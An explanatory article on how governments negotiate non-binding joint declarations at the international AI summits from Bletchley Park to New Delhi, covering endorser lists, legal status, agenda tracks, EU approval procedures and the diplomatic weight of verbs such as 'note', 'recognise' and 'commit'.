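# Drafting joint declarations at international AI safety summits, and proposals for an international AI body

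## The AI summits and what a joint declaration is

Since November 2023, governments have held a series of international summits on advanced artificial intelligence, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Heads of government or their ministers attend, along with academics, campaign groups and executives of the companies that build the largest AI models. Most of the summits have ended with a joint declaration (also called a communiqué or a statement), a text of a few pages in which governments set out their shared views on AI and what they intend to do about it. The declarations are not legally binding. The series has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or fixed membership. Each new host starts afresh, organising the summit, inviting the guests and leading the work on the text.

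Leaders seldom write the text. Each has an official, called a sherpa, who negotiates the wording beforehand. A government endorses the declaration by letting the host list its country as a supporter. No parliament has to ratify it, and a government can join late, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley text in October 2024, almost a year after the meeting.

The first summit dealt with frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published as host, defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrow, single-purpose systems that could cause a similar level of harm. The definition sets no numerical threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, and "today's" is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the definition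 now covers many ordinary models. Officials and researchers have generally used "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models at the time of speaking.

### The summits so far

The numbers in the table come from governments' published lists: the UK's for Bletchley, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) for Seoul, a copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) for Paris, and the latest list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) for New Delhi. The Bridgetown meeting was a special summit outside the main series. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), its hosts planned no negotiated outcome but expected calls to action and pledges. The meeting did produce a text, which is named in Xinhua's *Guterres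 calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

| Summit and date | Host | Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, leaders' session, 21 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
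| Seoul, ministers' session, 22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 18–19 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | Yes | Yes |
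| Bridgetown (special summit), 23 November 2026 | Barbados and the UN | Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity | None known | No endorsement known; a senior diplomat was due to attend | No endorsement known; Chinese experts were due to attend |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | – | – | – | – |

In July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates of the Geneva summit, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports. The United Arab Emirates will follow as host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

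Endorser counts are less reliable than they look. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the French presidency's own copy from the closing day, also numbers 58 states, but it lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. After the states, it lists international organisations and then bodies such as Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. A day later, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed a figure of 61 to the Élysée, although neither list contains 61 states. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) records that the New Delhi count rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 by 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. It has since risen to 92. Anyone who cites such a number should give its date and say whether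 it includes organisations.

The United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI industries, have endorsed the same summit text only twice, in 2023 and 2026. China endorsed neither Seoul text. The United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse the Paris text, citing national interests and regulatory concerns.

### From "safety" to "impact"

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. The next was called the AI Seoul Summit, and leaders there listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as related goals. France then held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. The Swiss government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the 2027 Geneva summit, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

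The wording of the declarations changed along with the title, which suggests that the new title was more than branding. At Bletchley in 2023, the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The New Delhi text does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". Judging by the similar wording, its drafters probably adapted one sentence from the Bletchley declaration. At Bletchley the governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was especially urgent, while in New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important.

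MeriTalk, an outlet that covers US government technology, connects the New Delhi wording with the Trump administration's position and notes that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that some policymakers saw New Delhi as continuing a move from governance to commerce that had begun in Paris. India asked for less than Britain had, and a text that names no dangers is easier to endorse, so the rise from 28 countries to 90 may not mean that agreement grew. The Bridgetown hosts put "AI Safety" back in the title of their meeting, which had no joint text to negotiate.

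### What a declaration is in law

A treaty is an agreement by which states bind themselves under international law. Most treaties need ratification at home, and a state that breaks one violates international law and may owe the others a remedy. At least one treaty covers AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in 2024. The summit declarations are not treaties, and their drafters chose wording that makes this clear. Treaties typically use "shall" to impose a duty, but none of the declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi contains the word. Instead, governments "affirm", "recognise", "resolve" or, most weakly, "take note". The New Delhi text uses "voluntary" ten times in about two pages.

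The European Union also classed the Paris statement as non-binding. The subject line of the Council of the European Union's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2025), a notice to the member states, includes the words "Approval of an NBI", where NBI stands for non-binding instrument. The member states still held a written vote on whether the European Commission should endorse the statement for the Union. The procedure opened on 5 February, the Council extended it twice, and it closed on the evening of the 6th with every delegation in favour. A government can endorse a statement without committing to every part of it. Italy voted in favour but attached a note reserving its decision on whether to join one of the initiatives in the text, a platform for public-interest AI, because it had too few details.

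A resolution of the UN General Assembly does not normally bind member states either, though the Security Council can adopt binding decisions. All 193 member states have a vote in the Assembly, which follows established rules of procedure, and a resolution can give UN staff a task and a budget. A summit declaration, by contrast, expresses the position of only the governments listed on it, and the summit's host has no standing staff to instruct.

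The chair's summary is weaker still as a record of agreement, because the host writes it alone and no other government can strike anything out. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), issued alongside the Bletchley Declaration, records that several participants wanted to put the companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing in due course. It also records a suggestion that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until somebody proves it safe, and another that governments should test models early in training. None of these proposals is in the Declaration. The summary shows that somebody raised these ideas at the summit, but the phrase "it was suggested" doesn't show who did or how many agreed.

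The declarations leave out military AI, although the British chair's summary briefly mentions it as a further risk. The French drafters used a footnote to limit their statement to civil uses, as they said earlier summits had done. The Bridgetown organisers also kept military AI out of their discussions.

### Why governments take the trouble

Non-binding declarations are appealing partly because governments can agree on them quickly, even with rivals. A treaty between the United States and China on frontier AI would take years, if it were possible at all. Both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which expresses concern about catastrophic harm, at the first summit.

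A declaration's wording can also carry over into later texts. Once a government has accepted a phrase, the phrase becomes "agreed language", which negotiators can reuse without reopening the old dispute. Governments therefore have reason to fight over the first text on a subject, even if they expect nothing to come of it directly. Likewise, a country that lets the word "risk" drop out of one declaration will find it harder to restore it in the next.

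A declaration can also start further work. In Seoul, the leaders annexed a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, which announced their ambition to build an international network for it. Their ministers went further the next day. They planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. No court could enforce these plans, but they give journalists, parliaments and other governments a date and something specific to ask about. Some practical results were not in a declaration's main text. On the second day at Bletchley, after the Declaration, countries agreed to support an independent scientific report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

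A voluntary text can also acquire force later through domestic law. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. The Paris Call is newer than the Paris summit statement and separate from it, and by Macron's count 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed it, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. If a large market adopted such a condition, companies would have to take the principles seriously, whatever their status in international law.

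Sceptics think most declarations never get that far. Nolan found that the New Delhi text had little operational detail and did not mention the concentration of computing power in a few countries and companies. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told her that the official outcome left out dangers people had discussed urgently in the corridors. Both complaints are fair about this text, but it is less clear whether they count against declarations in general, since the Bletchley governments did name the dangers.

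### The G7, the G20 and the UN

The summits run alongside older forums and borrow from them. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration, which are the G7 plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore, promised to keep helping to put that code into practice. The G20 adds China, India, Brazil and other large economies, but it appears in the Seoul and Paris texts only in lists of other initiatives. The UN has the widest membership by far. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Unlike the G7, the summits can include China, and their hosts can choose a small group and finish a text in months, which is harder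 at the UN. But the summits lack the standing of either forum. Perhaps for this reason, governments keep promising to avoid competition between forums. At Bletchley they resolved to work "through existing international fora", and in Paris they called for "complementarity and avoiding duplication".

### Institutes, bodies and regulators

At Bletchley the British government presented what it called the world's first AI safety institute. An AI safety institute is a national public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without the power to forbid anything. The companies present voluntarily committed to letting the British institute test models before release. Several other countries have since set up their own institutes, and some have dropped "safety" from the name. The British one is now the AI Security Institute.

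Such an institute belongs to one state. An international AI body is any standing organisation that governments set up together for AI, whatever its powers. It might only publish research or train officials. An international regulator is an international AI body that can set binding rules, inspect or enforce. A government can consistently support creating a body but refuse to give it these powers, so a drafter who writes only "international oversight" leaves open the main question of whether the body would be a regulator.

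Guterres's proposal in Bridgetown shows how easily this happens. He called on UN member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI risk management framework and, according to Xinhua, to develop it within a year. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". Three days earlier his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had told reporters that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described a framework that countries could use to build national safety infrastructure. On that description, the overseers could all be national. If they were international and only published test results, they would form an international AI body. If they could order a company to withdraw a model, they would be a regulator and would need a treaty or national laws to give them that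 power, because a declaration cannot.

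## Choosing the participants and dividing the summit into tracks

Before the sherpas negotiate the declaration's wording, the host decides who will attend the summit and what they will discuss. Governments that are not invited will probably have little chance to object to a phrase. The host also divides the summit into tracks, each with its own subject, participants and output. If a subject has no track, there may be nobody preparing text on it. The host also chooses which sessions to close and whether companies sit with governments or separately. Together, these choices rule out much of what the declaration might have contained.

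### The Bletchley agenda

The British government first narrowed the summit to two kinds of risk from frontier AI, according to its briefing, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). These were misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and to forums already working on them. It also planned for only about 100 participants. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a focused meeting. He expected a rough split between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society.

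In October 2023 the Guardian reported on a draft agenda for the summit. The first day was to have three tracks, on risks, mitigation and opportunities, as well as a short communiqué. The second day was to be for about 20 participants, including "like-minded" countries.

The organisers kept this structure but gave the tracks very unequal weight. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme, published on 16 October, had four roundtables on risks, four on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do about them, and only one panel on opportunities, which focused on education. The fourth risk roundtable went beyond the briefing to cover election disruption, bias, crime and inequality. According to the UK government's chair's summary, about 150 people attended. The summary also discusses current harms at length and says many participants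 wanted governments to tackle them as urgently as frontier risks.

Satariano and Specia's *Global leaders warn AI could cause 'catastrophic' harm* reports that the government released the Declaration on the first morning, so the roundtables can hardly have shaped it. Participants' views went into other documents, including the roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). According to these summaries, the group on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, thought that "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of frontier development might be suitable. The Declaration contains no such suggestion. A host who wants experts to influence the joint text has to convene them earlier, while the sherpas can still use their work.

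Companies took part in the roundtables but did not endorse the Declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed attendees as 27 governments besides the UK's, seven multilateral organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies, and 40 companies and industry groups. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reports that executives of medium-sized, publicly traded technology companies complained that only firms with the largest models could get in. That was not quite true, as the attendees also included young companies such as Conjecture and Imbue.

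Civil society groups objected more loudly. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter two days before the summit. They wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", and called it a "closed door event" whose subject was too speculative. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, published the letter in full.

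The UK government could point to its consultations before the summit. In its summary of them, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it counted 24 events, at which people raised the issues of jobs, deepfakes and discrimination. These events let people give their views but did not give them a seat at the summit. The government published the summary on 31 October, a day before the Declaration, and stated in it that the views were neither its policy nor a consensus.

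### The invitation to China

Sunak's decision to invite China was among the most disputed of the summit. Six days before it opened, he argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) adds that China had already written detailed rules for emerging technologies and had deployed AI tools that showed some of the risks. It also mentions that Chinese attendance would serve the host's own interest by making the summit matter more when several G7 leaders were staying away.

 

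Liz Truss, Sunak's immediate predecessor as prime minister, asked him to withdraw his invitation to China. In her letter, quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed". She also cited the removal of the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*.

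Beijing had its own conditions. In September the state-run China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) objected in advance to China being admitted to only part of the summit. China accepted its invitation, but Chatham House thought Beijing was keeping open the option to withdraw late, particularly after the United States tightened its controls on AI chips.

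Truss's point about compliance has little force against a text that imposes almost no duties, though it has more against an agreement on testing, where a government could gain something by cheating. China's presence did not force the host to drop the Declaration's strongest sentence, a warning of catastrophic harm, which China endorsed. Afterwards Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, claimed that every nation represented had signed, although New Zealand, which was on the guest list, did not join until 2024. An expert quoted by the University of Oxford credited Britain with starting a continuing forum that included China, when it could have copied the G7. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that China also took part in person in Seoul, but China endorsed neither text there.

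### The closed second day

On 2 November, Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, reconvened ministers separately. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak's track had two sessions, one for governments and international bodies and another that also included AI companies, academics and civil society.

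All the countries represented at Bletchley backed the scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, but far fewer backed the plan for testing models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as supporters of the plan, close to the 20 participants in the draft agenda. China and India are not among them. By closing the session, Britain got a more specific plan than the Declaration contained, with both companies and governments as participants, but most of the countries at the summit had no part in it.

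It remains unclear which meetings China attended that day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reports that China's science ministry said Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui had attended a ministerial meeting, although Britain had not listed China and Wu was missing from the group photograph. This may have been Donelan's meeting, since the chair's summary credits digital ministers with the commitment to the scientific report. But *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) places Wu in the "government leaders' meetings". Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had told Bloomberg TV that China might not belong in sessions for "like-minded countries". Reuters also mentions protocol, since Wu was junior to the others. Britain could have avoided much of the confusion by publishing a guest list for each session.

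### Seoul and Paris

In Seoul the hosts held the small meeting first. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme lists a leaders' session on 21 May, at which a limited number of participants reported on their Bletchley commitments. The ten countries and the EU that endorsed the leaders' declaration were the same governments that had met in closed session at Bletchley six months earlier and were named in the testing plan.

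Ministers met the next day in a larger group, with one session on safety and another on sustainability and resilience, which covered energy, jobs and misinformation. The plan for risk thresholds was in their statement, so the larger meeting produced the more specific commitment on that point. The countries that endorsed the statement were also not the same as the listed participants. The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has 20 governments, including China, but 27 countries endorsed the ministers' statement, and at least eight of them were not on the list.

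France set up a much larger structure to prepare its summit. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Each had an envoy and a contact group, and more than 700 people joined the groups' work from summer 2024. A steering committee of about 40 countries and institutions, with members from companies, universities and civil society, met five times to guide them. The trust track alone involved more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies. Outsiders could therefore help prepare the summit's outcomes months ahead, which few of them could do at Bletchley. Leaders joined at the end, for a dinner with a few leading figures in AI on 10 February and a plenary the next day.

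Five of the six priorities in the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris statement correspond to a summit track. The sixth, sustainability, had no track but was one of the summit's three aims. Safety, the main subject at Bletchley, was part of the trust track in Paris, and "safe" is one of seven adjectives in the list of priorities describing what AI should be. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* treats the change as a deliberate move by President Macron from risk management to optimism and adoption.

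### New Delhi's seven chakras

India organised its summit around three "sutras", or guiding principles, called People, Planet and Progress, and seven "chakras", or subjects. Each chakra had a working group, and more than 100 countries took part in the groups, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The group on economic growth, for instance, had an Indian co-chair, Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog, and was asked to find ways of spreading successful uses of AI, according to IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good*.

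The drafters gave each chakra its own section of the declaration, which usually explains in a few sentences why the subject matters and then introduces a voluntary product. The table is based on the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' copy of the declaration and the summary in CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026).

| Working group | Product in the declaration |
|---|---|
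| Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
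| Human Capital | Guiding principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure |

This design lets a host bring in many governments, because each can find a subject it cares about and none has to accept a duty in return. The Atlantic Council observes that the chakras "cast a wide net" but defends most of them as problems that countries need to coordinate on. Some of the summit's products may also outlast it. The OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026) lists a contribution to the Trusted AI Commons among the planned projects of GPAI, an international partnership on AI.

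Two of the working groups have different names in the text. "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". The Indian government was still using the old names on 8 February, less than two weeks before the summit ended. The changes look like the result of negotiation, though they could have been late edits. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* criticizes the safety track for concentrating on technical tools when countries also need legal and social reforms.

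### Narrow or broad

A narrow agenda with few guests suits a host who has little time and wants a definite result. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, judged that Bletchley had achieved its aims, "albeit narrow ones", and that two weeks earlier its package would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. But those left out have no obligation to support the result, and some will call it illegitimate. A broad agenda brings in more countries and more of the people AI affects. It also gives negotiators more subjects to trade against one another, and the easiest compromise is to mention every subject without committing to much on any of them.

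The Seoul ministers' statement suggests that the number of participants is only part of the explanation. Twenty-seven countries could agree to work on thresholds, perhaps because they had a session on safety and because China, which may have been the main objector, could decline to sign. For a drafter, the number of governments attending probably matters less than whether those with opposed interests must all accept the same paragraph.

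Dilution shows up early in the tracks' draft outputs. One sign is that several groups propose much the same thing, as at New Delhi, where three of the products are platforms for sharing tools or practices. Another is that a product has no deadline or no responsible body, and the New Delhi declaration gives neither for any of its products. A third is that the hardest subject loses its name or its own paragraph from one draft to the next.

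A track can block agreement when an important government rejects its subject. France had a track on global governance, and eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* reports that the British government cited "global governance" among its concerns when it declined to sign. India had no such track, and the United States endorsed the New Delhi text even though its representative, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his country would "totally reject" global governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Other things had changed since Paris, so the missing track may not have been decisive. Still, a host who expects such an objection can leave the subject out, as India did, or move it to a smaller session with a separate text, as Britain did with testing.

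## Negotiating the text, step by step

Once the host has settled the guest list and the tracks, its officials write a first draft of the declaration and begin collecting objections. The best public evidence of what happens next is a leaked draft from Bletchley and papers on the Paris and New Delhi texts from the Council of the European Union, where ministers and officials from the 27 member states meet. These sources cover the beginning and end of the process fairly well but contain little about the bargaining in between. The closest guide to that bargaining is practice at the UN, the G7 and the G20.

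### The first draft and the comments on it

Other governments have to ask for every change to the host's draft, and most will ask for only a few. Britain's draft of the Bletchley declaration was dated 16 October 2023, a little over two weeks before the summit. Officials had circulated it to attendees and wanted to settle the wording by 25 October, according to *UK pushes to label AI as capable of ‘catastrophic harm’*, a Bloomberg report in Gulf News. Governments therefore had nine days at most to comment. The draft already warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm", so any government that disliked the word "catastrophic" had to ask Britain to remove it, and the word stayed in the final declaration. In an accompanying document, Britain proposed an annual report on the science of AI safety, which became Bengio's report.

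In the G7 and G20, each sherpa's office sends the draft to the ministries it affects, which for AI would probably include technology, trade and justice. The office then returns a single set of written comments to the host. Useful comments include replacement wording. If a government writes only that a paragraph is "problematic", the host has to guess what would satisfy it.

### How the EU prepares its position

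EU countries endorse summit texts in their own names, and the European Commission also endorses them for the Union as a whole. Even when a text has no legal force, the Council of the EU has to endorse it before the Commission decides on it, as the EU explained in its answers to a questionnaire from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed the policy-making powers of the Council of the EU over such texts, and the Council's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017) introduced arrangements for sending them to the Council in good time.

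The member states authorise the Commission to negotiate and later approve the result. In between, the Commission reports to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, a group of national digital policy officials. The Paris dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The New Delhi dates come mainly from the Council's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) and from minutes of meetings of the member states' ambassadors, namely the Council's *Summary record Permanent Representatives Committee* (2026) for January and the Council's corresponding record for February.

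| Step | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Note on the Commission's plans | 19 November 2024 | 15 January 2026 |
| Authority to negotiate | 2 December 2024 | 28 January 2026 |
| Working party | Discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 | Had the summit on its agenda for 22 and 29 January; received the revised text on 10 February |
| Text for approval | 4 February 2025 | 13 February 2026 |
| Ambassadors' approval | 5 February 2025 | 18 February 2026 |
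| Dates on the summit text | 10–11 February 2025 | 18–19 February 2026 |

The EU's preparations for the Paris summit took eleven weeks up to the final vote. For New Delhi, it took less than five weeks to go from the first note to the ambassadors' approval. National officials sent written feedback on the Paris drafts, and the final version reflected it, according to the Council's note.

They had less to work with for New Delhi. The Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026) listed the summit for 5 February, but the Council issued a revised agenda without it the day before the meeting and gave no reason. The Council listed the summit only as a possible item for 10 February. That day the working party received the revised declaration, the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), nine days before the date in its opening paragraph. Three days later the text went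 forward for approval, unchanged, in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

Perhaps no member state objected in those three days, or it was too late to reopen a text that dozens of other governments had seen. A ministry that wanted a substantive change probably had to ask for it in January.

### Square brackets and sherpa meetings

At the UN, negotiators put square brackets around words that at least one government has not accepted. In the invented example "Governments [commit to] [will consider] [independent] testing of frontier AI models before release", the first two brackets hold rival verbs, only one of which can stay. The third holds a word that someone wants to add or remove. Brackets around a whole sentence usually mean a government wants to delete it. Negotiators call a text "clean" when no brackets remain.

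Governments can easily add brackets, so a bracketed text tends to grow. The chair can respond by replacing it with a compromise text that has no brackets. Governments that object must then argue against finished sentences. Hosts of AI summits may prefer this method. The Paris and New Delhi versions in the Council's files contain no square brackets, only blanks for the number of countries, although sherpas may have exchanged bracketed versions elsewhere.

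Sherpas then deal with whatever the written comments have not resolved. In the G7 and the G20, they meet several times a year. Their deputies go through much of the text line by line and leave the disputes that need political judgement to the sherpas. Governments often trade at this stage, and one will drop its brackets in one paragraph in return for a change in another. India's G20 sherpa, Amitabh Kant, said the paragraphs on Ukraine in the 2023 leaders' declaration took more than 200 hours of negotiation and 15 drafts. Britain allowed nine days for the Bletchley text, which would hardly have been enough for a dispute of that kind.

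### The deadline and political clearance

A host can end the exchange with a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless somebody objects before a deadline. The UN General Assembly adopted one in March 2020. Its resolutions normally come out of face-to-face talks (Global Policy Forum, 2020), but the pandemic had closed the building. The Assembly's president first consulted its General Committee, which helps to organise its work, and then sent the draft to every member state in a letter that set an exact deadline for objections, at least 72 hours away (United Nations, 2020). The UN also had to make the draft available in all its official languages (IISD, *UN bodies formalize silence procedure for decision making during pandemic*). A member state could ask for a vote during the silence period or after it (United Nations, *Decision-making of the General Assembly by a vote*,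 2020).

A silence procedure suits a text that is nearly finished. A government that dislikes a phrase but does not want a public fight can let the deadline pass. The deadline is hard on a small ministry that is still waiting for legal advice when the 72 hours run out. It is unclear whether any AI summit has used a silence procedure. If one did, the host could treat silence as agreement to the wording but not as endorsement of the declaration, because it could hardly list a country that never replied.

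The EU also has a silence procedure, but the Council of the EU keeps it for routine business such as answers to written questions from members of the European Parliament, as its *Summary record Permanent Representatives Committee* (2026) for early February shows. For the Paris statement, the Council instead asked each member state to "answer YES or NO" by noon the next day and to send any statement of its own at the same time, according to its *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

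This last approval is the political clearance. Outside the EU, it usually comes from a minister or the leader's office, and officials who have negotiated for weeks can still have a sentence cut at this point. The EU ambassadors approved the New Delhi text on 18 February, the first of the two dates in its title, and then still had to arrange a written vote.

### Publication and late endorsements

Britain published its declaration on the first morning of its summit. India had planned to publish on Friday, 20 February, but the text had still not appeared on Saturday afternoon, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The delay seems to have been more about adding endorsers than settling the wording. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on Friday that more than 70 had signed and that he hoped to pass 80: "We are just trying to maximize the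 number." When India released the text later on Saturday, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

The delay gave India a longer list of signatories, but others described the declaration before India published it. On Friday, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) quoted a sentence from the text, and Time reported that few other details were available.

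If the host leaves the list of endorsers open after publication, as Britain and India did, a late endorser must accept the published text. Sometimes a government is late only because its own procedure is slow. Ministers of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) met in Belgrade on 3–4 December 2024, but the Council of the European Union did not vote on their declaration until 18–19 December.

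### Verbs and softeners

Much of the bargaining is over verbs, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. The New Delhi clauses come from the 10 February draft that the Council of the EU circulated, and the Paris clauses come from the text that the Council sent to delegations three days before the summit. Neither text contains "intend", so the table uses "will", which is close in meaning.

| Verb | What a government concedes | A real clause |
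|---|---|---|
| Note, take note | That something exists | "we take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI" (New Delhi) |
| Recognise | That a statement is true or a need is real, which others can quote back later | "We recognize the need to enhance our shared knowledge" (Paris) |
| Welcome | Approval of something, often somebody else's work | "welcoming an observatory on the energy impact of AI" (Paris) |
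| Intend, will | A plan, which it can change without breaking a promise | "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" (Paris) |
| Commit | A promise, with a political cost if it fails | "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate a Global Dialogue on AI governance" (Paris) |

The UN General Assembly has formally decided that "takes note of" and "notes" are neutral terms that express neither approval nor disapproval. Diplomats would mostly agree on how to rank the other verbs by strength, but nobody has defined how much stronger "welcome" is than "recognise".

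Softeners reduce what the verb has conceded.

| Softener | What it takes back | A real clause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody can treat staying out as a breach | "industry-led voluntary measures" (New Delhi) |
| Where appropriate | Each government decides when the clause applies | "other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" (New Delhi) |
| Consider | Thinking about the matter is enough | "countries should consider the importance of a pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory ..." (Bletchley) |

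Drafters can use several qualifiers at once. In the New Delhi draft, governments "take note" of the charter on access to AI, which is "voluntary" and "non-binding" and applies "while respecting national laws". Any one of these would have been enough to avoid a duty. India may have needed all four to reassure different governments, or nobody may have thought it worth removing any.

The object of the verb often matters more than the verb. The New Delhi draft ends with governments that "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", which uses the strongest verb for something no one could fail to do. The Paris commitment concerned a specific event, the UN's Global Dialogue, and anyone can check that the UN held it in July 2026. A negotiator who can't get both a strong verb and a specific object should usually give up "commit" and keep the date or the named product. For example, "We intend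 to publish our test results by June" would be worth more than "we commit to transparency".

### Agreed language and deliberate ambiguity

A government that refuses agreed language has to explain what has changed since it accepted the words. The Paris drafters openly relied on this. They tied the sentence on the Global Dialogue to the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had adopted in 2024, and chose the word "reaffirmed" so that no government appeared to be promising anything new. They also called for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", the same three adjectives used in the title of a 2024 General Assembly resolution that the United States had proposed.

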